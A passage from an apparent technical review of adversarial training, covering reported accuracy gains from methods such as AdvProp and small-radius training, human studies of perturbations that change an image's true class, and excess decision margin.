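At a radius of 0.05, accuracy rose by 4.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.2 on CIFAR-100. The 2.2-point gain on Cars is less certain, because the network trained at 0.03 scored a point below the standard network. The largest gains on CIFAR came from large radii, which clearly lowered accuracy on Caltech-256 and Textures.

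When Salman and colleagues retrained all the weights on the new dataset instead of only the last layer, the average gain fell to 0.8 points. The gain was still statistically significant on eight datasets, and the other four showed no clear difference. A robust starting point is therefore likely to help little when the whole network is retrained, except perhaps on low-resolution images. Neither method makes the final classifier robust, because both train on unaltered images from the new dataset.

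### AdvProp

Adversarial training can also raise accuracy on ImageNet itself. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) began with a problem in batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales the values inside a network by their mean and variance over the current batch. Clean and adversarial images produce different means and variances, so the statistics of a batch that mixes them suit neither.

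Their method, AdvProp, uses one set of normalisation layers for clean images and another for altered ones, and shares all other weights. Each training step attacks a clean batch through the second set, then adds the loss on the clean images to the loss on the altered ones. At test time only the first set remains. With a five-step attack of four grey levels on ImageNet, the results were:

| Training | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-200 |
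|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (accuracy, %) | 76.7 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 79.3 |
| Clean and altered images, shared normalisation (change in points) | −3.2 | −1.8 | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| AdvProp (change in points) | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

The gains are small and reported without error bars, but all four networks improved, and so did the eight EfficientNets, a family numbered B0 to B7 in order of size. The best radius depended on the network's size. EfficientNet-B0 scored 77.6% at a radius of one grey level and 77.1% at four, compared with 77.3% for standard training. B7 scored 85.0% at one grey level and 85.2% at four, compared with 84.5% for standard training.

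A radius of four grey levels (4/255) is large compared with those in the previous tables. Training only on altered images at this radius lowered the clean accuracy of Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 by about twelve points. AdvProp avoids this loss by including clean images in every training step and normalising them separately from the altered ones, so its results are poor evidence that four grey levels is harmless in ordinary adversarial training.

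Xie and colleagues tested their trained networks on clean images using the normalisation layers meant for adversarial images. Accuracy fell from 77.1% to 73.7% for B0 and from 85.2% to 83.3% for B7. The two versions share all other weights, so these differences come from normalisation alone. Separate normalisation matters less for some large networks. B7 reached 85.1% with mixed batches and shared normalisation, nearly as much as with AdvProp. But ResNet-200 still lost 1.4 points with that setup, so size alone does not prevent the loss.

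AdvProp with a five-step attack takes about seven times as long as ordinary training, because each update needs five passes through the network for the attack, one for the clean batch and one for the altered batch. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that accuracy dropped to 66.8% when the original method was limited to a standard training budget, which allowed only 15 epochs.

### Corrupted images

Adversarial training at a small radius can lower clean accuracy somewhat and still be worthwhile if the classifier will be used on blurred, noisy or badly lit images. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained ResNet-18s and tested them on 15 kinds of corruption at five severity levels. Earlier work had mostly found that adversarial training did not help against such corruptions, but it had used public networks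 trained at large radii.

On CIFAR-10, training at a radius of 1/255 raised accuracy on corrupted images from 74.6% to 82.7%, while training at 8/255 gave 73.8%. The table shows the best setting of each method. ImageNet-100 is a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. AugMix augments the data by blending several distorted copies of an image, and the version in the table also penalises the model when its predictions differ between copies.

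| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 corrupted | ImageNet-100 clean | ImageNet-100 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| L-infinity adversarial | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
| L2 adversarial | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 55.2 |
| AugMix | 95.0 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 59.3 |

On CIFAR-10, L-infinity training raised accuracy by 8.1 points on corrupted images and lowered it by 1.8 points on clean ones. It therefore improves overall accuracy when more than about 18% of images are corrupted, assuming the corruptions resemble those in the test. On ImageNet-100, the gains were under one point.

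AugMix did better on every measure, with almost no loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a gain on ImageNet-100. It is the better method to try first when only corruptions matter. The noise results somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the test corruptions include Gaussian noise.

Kireev and colleagues chose the radius by its accuracy on the test corruptions, which could have inflated the result, but choosing it on separate corruptions led to the same conclusions. They also tried AdvProp, which normalises clean and adversarial images separately, on CIFAR-10. It scored 94.7% on clean images and 82.9% on corrupted ones, so separate normalisation removed most of the loss in clean accuracy but barely changed the gain on corrupted images.

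### Bird recordings

The largest gain outside images and text is in sound classification. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings of individual birds and tested them on long field recordings with wind, traffic and overlapping calls. Their attack altered the spectrogram, an image of the sound's frequencies over time. A radius of 0.1 means a tenth of the standard deviation of the spectrogram's values. The score is mean average precision, which is 1 when the network ranks every clip containing a species above every clip without it.

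For a ConvNeXt network, the scores on the dataset used to choose the radius were:

| Radius | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Training with a radius of 0.001, a hundredth of the chosen radius, already produced two thirds of the gain. This is probably because adversarial training also perturbed the network's weights and added a second loss term, and the baseline did neither. A run with both changes and a radius of zero would show how much the altered inputs contribute, but Heinrich and colleagues do not report one.

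On seven other datasets, which played no part in choosing the radius, the average score rose from 0.38 to 0.41. That is a third of the gain on the first dataset and a fairer estimate of what to expect. The network gained little robustness. Under a ten-step attack of radius 0.01, a tenth of the training radius, it still lost roughly 70% of its score, possibly because the training attack took only one step.

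### Word embeddings

A language model converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attack during training can change these numbers by any amount, however small, whereas the text itself can only change by whole characters.

Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, used a one-step attack with an L-infinity radius of 0.0001 while adapting language models to classification tasks. On a small subset of Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions, this raised clean accuracy by 23.6 points with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Two similar methods gained 16.0 and 13.3 points. When they retrained all the weights, the gain was only 1.3 points.

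A gain of 23.6 points is suspiciously large for such a small change. Full retraining on the same data barely benefited, so the LoRA baseline may have needed longer training or better settings. On BLESS, a task about how pairs of words relate, LoRA with 1,000 examples scored 89.81% without the attack and 89.83% with it, a difference far smaller than the spread between runs. Cohen and colleagues also found the embedding attack less effective when the model had to write an answer. For those tasks, they replaced it with rewordings from another language model.

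Random changes can also help. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) cites an earlier result in which random embedding noise raised a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's score from 29.79% to 64.69% on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) shuffled words in training instructions or removed common ones, which sometimes improved results on standard benchmarks. However, Cohen and colleagues found their attack better than random noise on Banking77 questions with deleted or swapped words, which suggests that the direction of the change matters at least in that setting.

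### Possible reasons for the gains

One explanation for the gains in clean accuracy is that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, as Kurakin and colleagues suggested. If so, the gains should be largest when data are scarce or the network is large. Cohen and colleagues' gains grew as they reduced the training data, and AdvProp helped large networks more than small ones. Both results fit this explanation, though any other form of regularisation would probably show the same pattern.

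A second explanation is that adversarial training makes the loss change more smoothly around each input. A small L2 attack raises the loss in proportion to the length of the loss gradient with respect to the input. Training at a small radius is therefore nearly the same as standard training with a penalty on that length, and applying the penalty directly should work equally well.

In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) smoothed a network by penalising its response along its most sensitive directions, without running any attack. On MNIST, this matched the robustness of three-step PGD training for perturbations up to 2% of the image's L2 norm, and of 40-step PGD training up to 1.2%. PGD training was better beyond those sizes. On corrupted images, Kireev and colleagues found that a gradient penalty helped much less than adversarial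 training, even after they tuned its strength. Smoothing may therefore explain the robustness that adversarial training gives at small radii without explaining its gains on corrupted images.

The third explanation is that the network relies less on weak features such as fine texture. Unlike regularisation, this explanation predicts gains mainly on data that differ from the training set, and possibly a loss on data that resemble it. Consistent with this, Kireev and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks became more accurate on corrupted images and less accurate on clean ones. AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy by 0.7 points on ImageNet but by 4.8 points on a version with the original textures replaced. The transfer results also fit, since the largest gains were on CIFAR images enlarged to ImageNet size, which contain little fine detail.

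The bird study offers weaker support. Datasets that differed more from the training recordings tended to gain more, but the rank correlation was only 0.43 for the attack that gave the larger gains. With seven datasets, the correlation needs to be about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level.

### Testing for a gain

For 224-pixel photographs, L2 radii of 0.05, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 are a sensible first set. Training at these radii lowered the clean accuracy of Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 by 0.2 to 2.6 points. For CIFAR-sized images, the best values in Kireev and colleagues' search were an L2 radius of 0.1 and an L-infinity radius of 1/255, so a range from a quarter to twice those values should be wide enough.

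The gains are often a few tenths of a point, too small to establish with a single run. If the standard deviation across runs is 0.1 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a gain of 0.2 points would be about three standard deviations. The radius should be chosen on validation data and the gain measured on separate data.

Four controls help identify where a gain comes from:

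1. Run the adversarial training code with the radius set to zero. This keeps any extra loss terms, weight perturbations and normalisation layers, and removes only the altered inputs.
2. Give standard training the same amount of computation, through more epochs or a larger network.
3. Replace the attack with random noise, at two strengths. Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε/√d per pixel value has about the same L2 length as the attack. Noise with standard deviation ε is much longer, but reaches about as far as the attack along the gradient.
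4. Train with a strong augmentation method such as AugMix, with and without the attack.

The stronger noise is the more demanding comparison. When half the images were noisy, Kireev and colleagues' best noise level on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.1, equal to their best L2 radius. The noise's L2 norm was 55 times that of the adversarial change, but its typical component along any one direction was also 0.1. Their search was coarse, so the match could be a coincidence.

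If noise or AugMix produces the same gain as the attack, or if the gain disappears once both networks use strong augmentation, the benefit is ordinary augmentation and the attack is wasted computation. Xie and colleagues' comparison with AutoAugment, a learned set of image distortions, shows both outcomes. For EfficientNet-B0 at four grey levels, AutoAugment added 0.5 points to the basic recipe, AdvProp added 0.3, and the two together added 0.3, so the attack added nothing beyond AutoAugment. For B7 the gains were 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2 points, so the attack added 0.7 points beyond AutoAugment.

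## Checking whether the radius contains images of another class

A change of a fraction of a grey level never turns a photograph of a frog into a photograph of something else. A large enough change can, and adversarial training still attaches the old label to the result. A label-changing perturbation is a change within the radius after which people would give the image a different label, or none. Such changes could lower clean accuracy in five steps:

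1. The ball around a photograph of a frog contains images that people would call a deer.
2. The training attack searches for changes that raise the loss, so it tends to find these images once the network has learned what deer look like.
3. The loss still uses the label "frog".
4. To lower the loss, the network gives less weight to whatever made the image look like a deer.
5. Real deer have the same features, so the network recognises fewer unaltered deer.

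Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, show a CIFAR-10 frog that looks partly like a deer after a perturbation of 16/255. They attribute the large drop in clean accuracy at that radius to this conflict between an image's label and its appearance. The conflict differs from the loss of weak features in the Gaussian model, where the attack cancels evidence that people may never have noticed, because the evidence for "deer" is real and people can see it.

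Readers can check the first three steps by looking at altered images. The last two are harder to check because clean accuracy is measured only on unaltered images, and a network might learn to ignore deer-like features only in altered images of frogs.

### Two definitions of robust error

Let h(x) be the label that a person would give to image x, and f(x) the classifier's answer. In these symbols, the usual robust error is

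$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\ne h(x)\}\Big]$$

The alternative compares the classifier's answer with the correct label of the altered image:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\ne h(x')\}\Big]$$

The first definition requires a classifier to give the original answer throughout the ball, while the second requires the correct answer for each image in it. If x shows a frog and x′ a deer, answering "deer" for x′ is an error under the first definition only, so even a person who labels every image correctly would fail the first test. The two definitions are identical when no change within the radius alters the correct label.

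Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, used a more lenient version of the second definition. They count a change as adversarial only if the classifier was right before it and the change alters the classifier's answer but not the person's label, so changing a frog into a deer doesn't count. Under this definition, they proved that robustness and clean accuracy do not conflict if the person's labels are the best possible ones, because a classifier that always agrees with the person then has no adversarial error and the lowest possible clean error.

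They also found that the usual definition does not lower clean accuracy if there is a classifier with the best possible clean accuracy whose prediction stays constant within ε of every input that can occur. If no such classifier exists, putting enough weight on the adversarial part of the loss lowers clean accuracy.

Their example has two squares, each two units wide, with a gap of two units between them. In the right square 70% of the points have the label +1, and in the left square 70% have the label −1. Any boundary inside the gap gives the best possible clean accuracy, 70%. A boundary in the middle of the gap is at least one unit from every point, so an L-infinity radius of up to 1 does not reduce clean accuracy.

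At a radius of 1.2, an attacker can push the points in a tenth of each square across the boundary in the gap, and robust accuracy falls to 0.9 × 70%, or 63%. A classifier that always answers +1 has 50% accuracy with or without the attack. Among classifiers with a single vertical boundary, the one with its boundary in the gap therefore has the highest robust accuracy until the radius reaches about 1.57. Beyond that, always answering +1 is better, and clean accuracy drops from 70% to 50%. If the adversarial part of the error has ten times the weight of the clean part, the drop occurs at a radius of about 1.06. When Suggala and colleagues trained linear classifiers on this data, clean error likewise stayed at 30% up to a radius of 1 and could rise beyond it.

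A milder form of the problem arises even when the radius is too small to change any label. Suppose an image is a cat with probability 90%, and a slightly altered version is a cat with probability 60%. The usual robust loss pushes the network towards 90% on both. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that a model that gives exactly the right probability for every image therefore does not minimise this loss.

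They proposed matching the right probabilities at each altered image instead. Nobody knows these probabilities for real photographs, so they derived bounds. For any distance D between two lists of probabilities, let C be the largest change in the right probabilities p within the ball, averaged over images:

$$C=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}D\big(p(x),\,p(x')\big)\Big]$$

The new error is at most the usual error plus C, and at least the absolute difference between the usual error and C. While the usual error is high, lowering it also lowers the upper bound on the new error. Once the usual error is below C, reducing it further raises the lower bound, so the model can get worse while its training loss improves. C never decreases as the radius grows.

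Pang and colleagues assumed in their experiments that the likeliest label never changes within the ball, so both definitions give the same error count. They replaced the KL divergence, the usual measure of mismatch between probabilities, with a squared difference. In TRADES on CIFAR-10, this raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.50% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.14% to 49.44%, averaged over five runs. In ordinary adversarial training, clean accuracy fell from 82.46% to 82.13% while accuracy under attack rose by a point. The new loss contains no information about which altered images have become ambiguous. The two-point gain in TRADES is therefore good evidence that its usual loss lowers clean accuracy more than necessary, but only weak evidence that it does so because label probabilities change within the ball.

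### Digits that people relabel

A classifier that labels every image "3" is useless, yet no change to an image can alter its answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses this extreme case to argue that robustness can come from ignoring features that matter. Its next example is a network that first rounds every pixel of a handwritten digit to black or white. Most changes smaller than half the pixel range don't affect the network's output. But if someone draws a 4 over a 1 in grey strokes just faint enough to be rounded away, the rounded image is the same as before.

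To find such images systematically, they altered MNIST digits without using any network:

1. Take a test digit, such as a 1, and choose a class that it could plausibly become, such as 4 or 7.
2. Rotate, shift, slant and resize the training images of that class by moderate amounts, and pick the version closest to the test digit.
3. Move each pixel of the test digit towards that version by at most the radius.

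Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) extended the study to a second radius. One of them also altered digits by hand in an image editor that kept the changes within the perturbation limit.

| L-infinity radius | Grey levels | Method | Digits that people relabelled |
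|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | 0% |
| 0.3 | 77 | Automatic | 21% |
| 0.3 | 77 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | 102 | Automatic | 37% |
| 0.4 | 102 | By hand | 88% |

The result at 0.3 depends on how much agreement counts as a new label. Jacobsen and colleagues report that at least 70% of raters agreed on a new digit for only 14 of the 100 images, and on the original digit for 74. But each measured share of changed digits is a minimum, since a better search might change digits that this one could not. At 0.4 the automatic method clearly missed most of the possible changes.

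Tramèr and colleagues then tested networks on the digits that people had relabelled. Of those altered by 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33%, but this was only seven digits. A network trained with PGD at that radius agreed on none. In the earlier study the ordinary network had also missed every one, so those results alone did not show that adversarial training reduced agreement with people. Tramèr and colleagues found stronger evidence by training a series of networks at radii from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training radius, the less often the network agreed with people, and even networks trained below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary one.

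They also tested a network whose makers had proved that it keeps the correct label on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with the people 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it guarantees only that the network keeps the original label, which is wrong for many digits after changes of this size.

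### Why no single radius avoids both errors

Tramèr and colleagues explain the trade-off using ε\*(x), the size of the smallest change that gives an image x a different class. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel doesn't change its class, but the shift can be larger than ε\*(x) in the chosen norm. A network trained at a radius below ε\*(x) may therefore misclassify the shifted digit. If a network's prediction stays the same under every change within a radius above ε\*(x), it gives the original label to an image that now shows another digit.

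A better distance would solve this problem if it placed every image of x's class closer to x than any image of another class. Constructing such a distance is provably as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With that distance, a classifier could store one example of each class and give any new image the label of the nearest example.

This trade-off is between two kinds of error on altered images, and it need not affect clean accuracy. In Tsipras and colleagues' MNIST experiments, adversarial training at a radius of 0.3 lowered clean accuracy by only about two percentage points, although at least a seventh of the digits can change class within that radius. The fifth step of the argument, that a model which ignores evidence will misread clean images, therefore does not necessarily follow.

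To explain how this can happen, Tramèr and colleagues constructed a problem with two main features. The first is +½ or −½ and defines the true class. The second is +1 or −1 and has no necessary connection with the class, but its sign matches the class in, say, 99% of a tidy dataset. The problem also has many weak features, which a large attack makes useless. At a radius of 0.6, an attacker can reverse the first feature, and so change the true class of any input, but cannot reverse the second. Adversarial training with the original labels therefore favours a classifier that uses only the second feature. Measured against those labels, this classifier scores 99% on both clean and attacked inputs, but it can be wrong about the true class of every attacked input.

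In this example, label changes lower clean accuracy by one point. If the second feature agreed with the class only 80% of the time, they would lower it by 20 points. The size of the drop therefore depends on how good a substitute the network can find for the evidence it has to ignore. MNIST has good substitutes. Tramèr and colleagues mention the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 in that dataset but is little help with handwritten eights in general. Photographs vary more in position, lighting and background, so their substitutes are probably worse.

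### People and photographs at 8/255

An MNIST radius of 0.3 is almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. Addepalli and colleagues treat changes within the CIFAR-10 radius as imperceptible and assume that they don't change the label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption with human participants.

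They first trained a large network at 8/255, mostly on synthetic images. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack, so it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images after the attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, labelled all 2,629 attacked images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

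An altered image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the correct label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, about 284, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network, often because the image clearly showed that class. The other invalid images were too ambiguous to label. Assuming people would have correctly labelled all 7,371 images that the network got right, average human accuracy on the attacked test set was 90.46%.

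The attack accounts for about 6.6 of the missing 9.5 points. The 90.46% implies that the three people correctly labelled about 64% of the 2,629 altered images. Their accuracy on the unaltered versions was about 25 points higher, or 89%, so they also mislabelled roughly 290 of the originals, which accounts for the other 3 points or so. The network had misclassified 632 of the images before any attack.

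The figure could also be too high or too low for other reasons. The labellers were three colleagues who know the project, which is a small and unusual sample. They labelled the altered images first, which may have made the originals easier, and they had to choose one of the ten classes even when they saw none of them. But the attack was designed to fool the network rather than people, and nobody looked at the other 7,371 images, so a deliberate search for label changes, like the one on MNIST, might find more.

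Clean accuracy depends on the altered images the network sees in training, but there is much less evidence about them. The training attack takes ten PGD steps and is weaker than AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues show one example, a horse that looks like a cross between a horse and a dog after the training attack and like a dog after AutoAttack. Label changes can therefore happen in training at 8/255, but one image is not enough to estimate how often.

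On CIFAR-10, the evidence of label changes is stronger at larger radii. Suggala and colleagues cite a user study in which perturbations of about 25/255 changed the labels people gave. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Tsipras and colleagues in which perturbations of 32/255 could gradually move an image from one class to another.

Label changes also occur in larger images. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that small changes to an image could strongly and precisely alter the category people saw. Bartoldson and colleagues describe these as changes of small L2 norm to high-resolution ImageNet images. The changes had this effect only when computed from adversarially trained networks, not ordinary ones. Gaziv and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds, because a network is an imperfect model of human vision and may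 miss changes that would work. They leave open whether a small change can alter the perceived category of every image.

A network early in adversarial training is not yet robust, so the perturbations that fool it probably look like noise. Label changes should become more common as the network improves, and the strong network of Bartoldson and colleagues probably produced more of them than a typical ResNet-18 does.

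### Distances between real images

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion by measuring the L-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. If every such distance is more than twice the perturbation radius, the balls of that radius around images with different labels don't overlap, so a classifier can label every point in them correctly.

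| Dataset | Usual radius in their experiments | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 27 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 12 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 23 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicate images with conflicting labels and a few very noisy ones. Distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger than these in all four datasets. By this measure, the radius for CIFAR-10 could be as large as 27/255, more than three times the usual one.

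Yang and colleagues then proved that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier gives each input the label of the class that contains the nearest possible image. If an attacker moves an image of a frog by less than r, the changed image is less than r from the original but more than r from every image of another class, because the original was at least 2r from all of them. The classifier therefore still labels it "frog".

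Yang and colleagues concluded that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in these datasets. But the classifier in the proof requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, and no training set contains them all. They acknowledge that their measurements cover only the images in the datasets, and suggest that some dogs look like cats but that curated benchmarks mostly leave out such photographs.

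### How both findings can be true

Yang and colleagues measured the distances between real images in a dataset, while the human studies tested images that an attacker or an editor had made. Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird looks like a deer after a change of eight grey levels. Every deer in the training set differs from the original bird by at least 54 grey levels in some pixel value, so it still differs from the altered bird by at least 46. A classifier that answers "bird" for the altered image would therefore disagree with the people who look at it without contradicting any label in the dataset.

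A large L-infinity distance is also weak evidence that two images look different, because it depends only on the pixel value that differs most. Two photographs of the same frog, taken a moment apart, can easily differ by 54 grey levels at the edge of a leaf. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so nearly any two photographs will almost certainly differ greatly in at least one of them. This is partly why the distances between classes are large.

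Different classes in MNIST are at least 0.737 apart, so a classifier can label every image in the dataset correctly under perturbations up to a radius of about 0.37. But at a radius of 0.3, people gave a different label to 21% of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered automatically. Many of the altered digits resemble rotated or shifted digits, which MNIST lacks because its digits are centred and straightened.

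Tramèr and colleagues tested this explanation by adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack. This supplied some of the missing images, and high robust accuracy became harder to reach as the radius grew. The resulting networks' labels for the altered digits matched people's more often, though networks trained at large radii still matched them less often than an ordinary network did. A large radius conflicts more directly with a dataset's labels when the dataset covers more of what people can recognise.

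In the terms of Suggala and colleagues, the usual definition of robust error requires no loss of clean accuracy on the images in these datasets, because some boundary between the classes stays far enough from all of them. People draw their boundaries elsewhere, sometimes within eight grey levels of a real image. Their boundaries matter more for a system that will be given images unlike those in its dataset.

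### How much clean accuracy label changes cost at 8/255

People gave 90.46% of the attacked images their original labels, which suggests a limit on robust accuracy measured against those labels. This doesn't limit clean accuracy, which is measured on unaltered images. We therefore can't simply equate the 9.5 points that people missed with the 9 to 11 points of clean accuracy that Hou and Liu's CIFAR-10 networks lost at 8/255.

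Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network at 8/255 that reached 93.68% clean accuracy, while Hou and Liu's WideResNet-28-10 reached 86.40% at the same radius. Bartoldson's network was 7.3 points more accurate. It was larger and trained on far more images, but the radius and the rule for labelling altered images were the same. The radius therefore makes at most the remaining 6.3 points of error unavoidable, through label changes or anything else, and some of those errors would occur without adversarial training too.

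The shape of the curve gives a tighter estimate of how much of the loss comes from label changes. Label changes should be very rare at one or two grey levels and become more common as the radius grows, so the loss they cause should start near zero and then grow faster. The MNIST curve has this shape. On CIFAR-10, however, 6.6 points of the 11.0-point loss in Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 had already appeared by 4/255. If hardly any labels change within 4/255, which is plausible but was not tested in any of these studies, label changes can explain at most the last 4.4 points, and features lost to the attack and other causes must have contributed to those too.

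Label changes also seem too rare to do much damage. A network would learn to label deer-like features "frog" only if a large share of the images with those features were wrongly labelled that way. Bartoldson and colleagues used a stronger attack than the one in training and found about 284 images that showed a definite wrong class, an average of 28 for each class of 1,000 test images. Label changes could still matter where they are concentrated, for instance between cats and dogs.

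Yang and colleagues' results suggest a different main cause. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly and gave about 93% of attacked ones their original labels. On clean test images it scored 83.51%, compared with 93.81% for standard training. As in Raghunathan and colleagues' experiment, the network fitted its training set, and most of the accuracy loss appeared only on new images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting, raised clean test accuracy to 85.20%. This evidence is only suggestive, because memorising a few deer-like frogs could itself make a network worse at recognising new deer.

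Perturbations that change the class people see in an image probably lower clean accuracy by one or two percentage points at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and by very little at 4/255 or below. A direct test would be to remove or relabel the training images altered in this way and retrain. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing them but report no such experiment. At 16/255 and above, these class changes account for more of the lost accuracy, which is why Addepalli and colleagues developed a training method that lets the network's prediction change with the image.

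### A check to run on a new dataset

The number of label changes depends on the images, so the results for CIFAR-10 are a poor guide to X-rays or road signs. A small study takes a few hours of people's time once a robust network is available.

1. **Measure distances.** For each training image, find the nearest image with a different label in the norm used for training. Look at every pair closer than 2ε. Many will be duplicates or labelling mistakes, which need correcting anyway. Any genuine pair is a direct conflict, because the image halfway between the two lies inside both balls. Finding no such pairs does not show that the radius is safe, as MNIST demonstrates.
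2. **Alter a sample.** Train a network at the proposed radius and use it to attack about 200 randomly chosen training images. An ordinary network is unsuitable, because its attacks rarely change what people see. Make one set with the training attack and another with an attack aimed at the most similar other class, using the full radius. The first set estimates how often training uses a wrong label, and the second looks for the worst that the radius allows.
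3. **Add controls.** Include the unaltered images and copies in which every pixel value moves by ε in a random direction. These show how many labels change because the images are hard or noisy.
4. **Ask people who do not know the labels.** Use at least five per image, show each person only one version of any image, and offer "can't tell" as an answer. For medical images the raters have to be specialists. A language model is a risky substitute unless it agrees with people on a sample: GPT-4 correctly labelled 44% of the altered images of Bartoldson and colleagues, compared with about 64% for the three people.
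5. **Count the changes.** Among images whose unaltered version most raters label correctly, count those whose altered version most raters label differently or can't label. Subtract the rate for random noise. With 200 images, finding none means that the true rate is probably below 1.5%, while finding 15 means that it is probably between 4% and 12%.
6. **Repeat at half the radius, and list the results by pair of classes.** Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits were much easier to confuse than others, so a low average can hide one pair for which the radius is far too large.

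The list of pairs also helps to show whether label changes are lowering clean accuracy. Comparing the clean test errors of the adversarially trained network with those of a standard one shows which pairs of classes account for the extra mistakes. If label changes are responsible, these should fall mainly on the pairs that people confused in the altered images. If they are spread over pairs that nobody confused, the cause is more likely to be lost features, a shortage of data or a boundary that has moved too far.

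## Correcting excess margin with helper examples

Adversarial training at 8/255 has to keep the decision boundary more than eight grey levels from a photograph of a frog, but the objective doesn't prevent it from pushing the boundary twenty grey levels away. If unaltered photographs of deer lie in the extra space, the network labels them "frog". These errors should be easier to undo than the loss of weak features, because moving the boundary back to just outside the radius would correct the deer labels and still protect the frog photograph.

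Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, examined how a deep network's decision boundary changes during adversarial training. They reported an "unwarranted increase in the margin along certain adversarial directions" and concluded that it lowers accuracy. Their method, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds training images from beyond the perturbation radius and gives them a different label.

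### Margin along an attack direction

In a particular direction, the boundary may be much further from an image than it is at its nearest point. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, define the margin of an image x along a direction v of length 1 as

$$m(x,v)=\min |a| \quad\text{such that } x+av \text{ lies on the boundary}$$

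The direction v is the change PGD makes to the image, divided by the length of that change. The margin is how far the image can move along v before the network's prediction changes. A comparison between a standard network and an adversarially trained one should use the same v for both, because running PGD on each network would give different directions.

As Liang and colleagues describe the finding, adversarial training makes networks robust by increasing their average margin, but it increases the margin along attack directions more than robustness requires.

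A margin larger than the radius does no harm by itself. The distances measured by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues show that a boundary could stay well over eight grey levels from every CIFAR-10 training image without misclassifying any. Excess margin lowers test accuracy only where it pushes the boundary past unseen images of another class.

### A frog and a deer on a line

Suppose the images lie on a line along one attack direction, with positions measured in grey levels. A training image of a frog is at 0 and one of a deer is at 40. A standard network switches from "frog" to "deer" at 6, because it relies on a faint detail that changes quickly along this line. With a training radius of 8, the attack moves the frog to 8 and the deer to 32.

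Let the robust network's probability of "deer" at position t be 1/(1 + e^(b−t)), where b is the position of its boundary. The loss on the attacked frog is then

$$\ln\big(1+e^{\,8-b}\big)$$

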